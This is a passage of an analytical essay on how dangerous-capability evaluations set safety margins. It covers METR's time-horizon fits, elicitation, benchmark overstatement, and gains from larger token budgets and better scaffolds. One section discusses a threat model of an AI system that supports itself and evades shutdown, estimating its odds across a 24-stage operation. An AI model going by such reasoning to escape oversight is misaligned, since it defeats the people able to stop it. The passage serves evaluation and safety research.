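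Better elicitation can lower an agent's 50% horizon because of how the curve is fitted. When METR altered Opus 4.6's data so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered record was strictly better. With no failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve could drop more steeply, and it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. An evaluator who fixes an agent's silly mistakes on short tasks could therefore lower the number to which the margin applies. The evaluator should check both horizons before concluding that the fixes made the agent worse.

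### Whether benchmarks overstate real-world ability

METR also made an allowance in the opposite direction from a margin. It has found that agents rarely do as well in real settings as on benchmarks, so it treated the projected horizon as a rough upper limit on what they could do in practice. If benchmark scores overstate how well agents do real work, some underelicitation does no harm.

There is good evidence for the first part of this argument. Agents that could solve many hour-long programming tasks also made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software maintainers rejected half of the code changes that passed SWE-bench's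 tests, because the code was poor or ignored the project's conventions.

METR applied the argument to two dangers, one of which was AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold. If checking and correcting an agent's code takes a fraction r of the time it would have taken to write it, the work can go at most 1/r times as fast. The limit is fivefold if r is 20% and tenfold if r is 10%. METR thought checking would often take more than 10% of the time, so a tenfold gain would require agents that need almost no supervision. Even at the 20-hour bound, METR expected agents to fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks.

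The other danger was an AI system that supports itself and evades shutdown, which would require a long series of successes against people trying to stop it. If an operation has 24 stages, an agent that completes each with 90% reliability and can't recover from a failure will complete all of them 8% of the time. Real agents can often retry, so the true figure could be higher, but an agent may not get a second attempt if the police discover it.

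Part of the evidence has since weakened, though the newer estimates are still far below tenfold. METR's early-2025 study of experienced open-source developers found that AI brought them little or no benefit, at a time when agents already had horizons of about an hour. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that newer tools do speed developers up. It adds that the true effect is probably larger than measured, because some developers avoided the study, or kept tasks out of it, when they expected AI to help a lot. In a separate METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent put the change in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times, though METR doubts that the effect is so large.

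It is harder to defend the claim that benchmark overstatement offsets underelicitation than the claim that benchmarks overstate ability. The offset works only if the overstatement is at least as large as the elicitation gap. If better elicitation would double a measured horizon of three hours and real conditions would cut the result to a third, the practical horizon is two hours and the measured figure is safe. If better elicitation would quadruple the measured horizon instead, the practical horizon is four hours and the measured figure is too low. Nobody seems to have measured both factors for the same model on the same kind of work.

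The overstatement also varies with the threat. Running a business involves vague goals and other people, while a hacker's agent can usually tell whether an exploit worked, and making a training program faster has a clear measure of success. An evaluator who applied the overstatement found in running vending machines to cyberattacks could badly underestimate the danger.

Some of the difference may itself be underelicitation. Developers and evaluators have tuned agents for programming tests far more than for organising parties, and an agent with better prompts and tools might do both. If so, better elicitation could improve the poor real-world results, and an evaluator who lowers the benchmark score to account for them adds to the error that the margin was supposed to correct. METR's argument seems reasonable as support for a conclusion with plenty of room to spare, as in November 2025, but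 it would be a poor basis for clearing a model whose score was close to a threshold.

### Users with larger budgets and better tools

After a release, far more people work on a model than any evaluator employs. A comment on the forum post *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* points out that the most capable version of a model does not exist yet when the company releases it, because other people have yet to build the best scaffolds and fine-tuned variants. If each of 500 independent outside teams has a 1% chance of finding a technique that doubles the horizon, the chance that at least one finds it is over 99%, and the others can then copy it.

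METR left misuse out of its assessment and considered only OpenAI's further development, so its projection was not meant to address improvements by outsiders. The projection still gives some protection, because six months of growth at the two rates METR considered lengthens the time horizon by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8. If METR is right that models at the projected level would be safe, outsiders would have to improve the present model beyond that level to make it dangerous in the ways METR assessed.

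AISI's estimate of the leading models' time horizon on hacking tasks grew about sevenfold when the models had a larger token budget. A margin of 1.5 or even 2.8 times would not have covered that difference, and a criminal group can buy the extra tokens on the day of release. But GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gained little from extra tokens on METR's software tasks, so a margin taken from one kind of task can be far too small for another. Evaluators should test with the larger budget wherever they can afford it and keep the margin for improvements that nobody can test yet.

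An evaluator could retest old models 6 and 12 months after release, on the same tasks but with the best tools then available, to measure how much their scores had improved. The ratio of the new score to the old would show how large a margin the original score should have been multiplied by. If the ratios for five models were 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6 and 3, a margin of 1.6 would have covered four of them, and covering all five would have required a margin of 3.

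METR's move from its Vivaria software to Inspect in January 2026 came close to such an experiment, although METR did it for other reasons. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly worse on the original tasks in Inspect than in Vivaria, and GPT-4o's estimated horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6. A retest would therefore need fresh tuning for each old model. It would also need access to the models. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. Developers could solve that problem by keeping old versions available to evaluators after they stop selling them.
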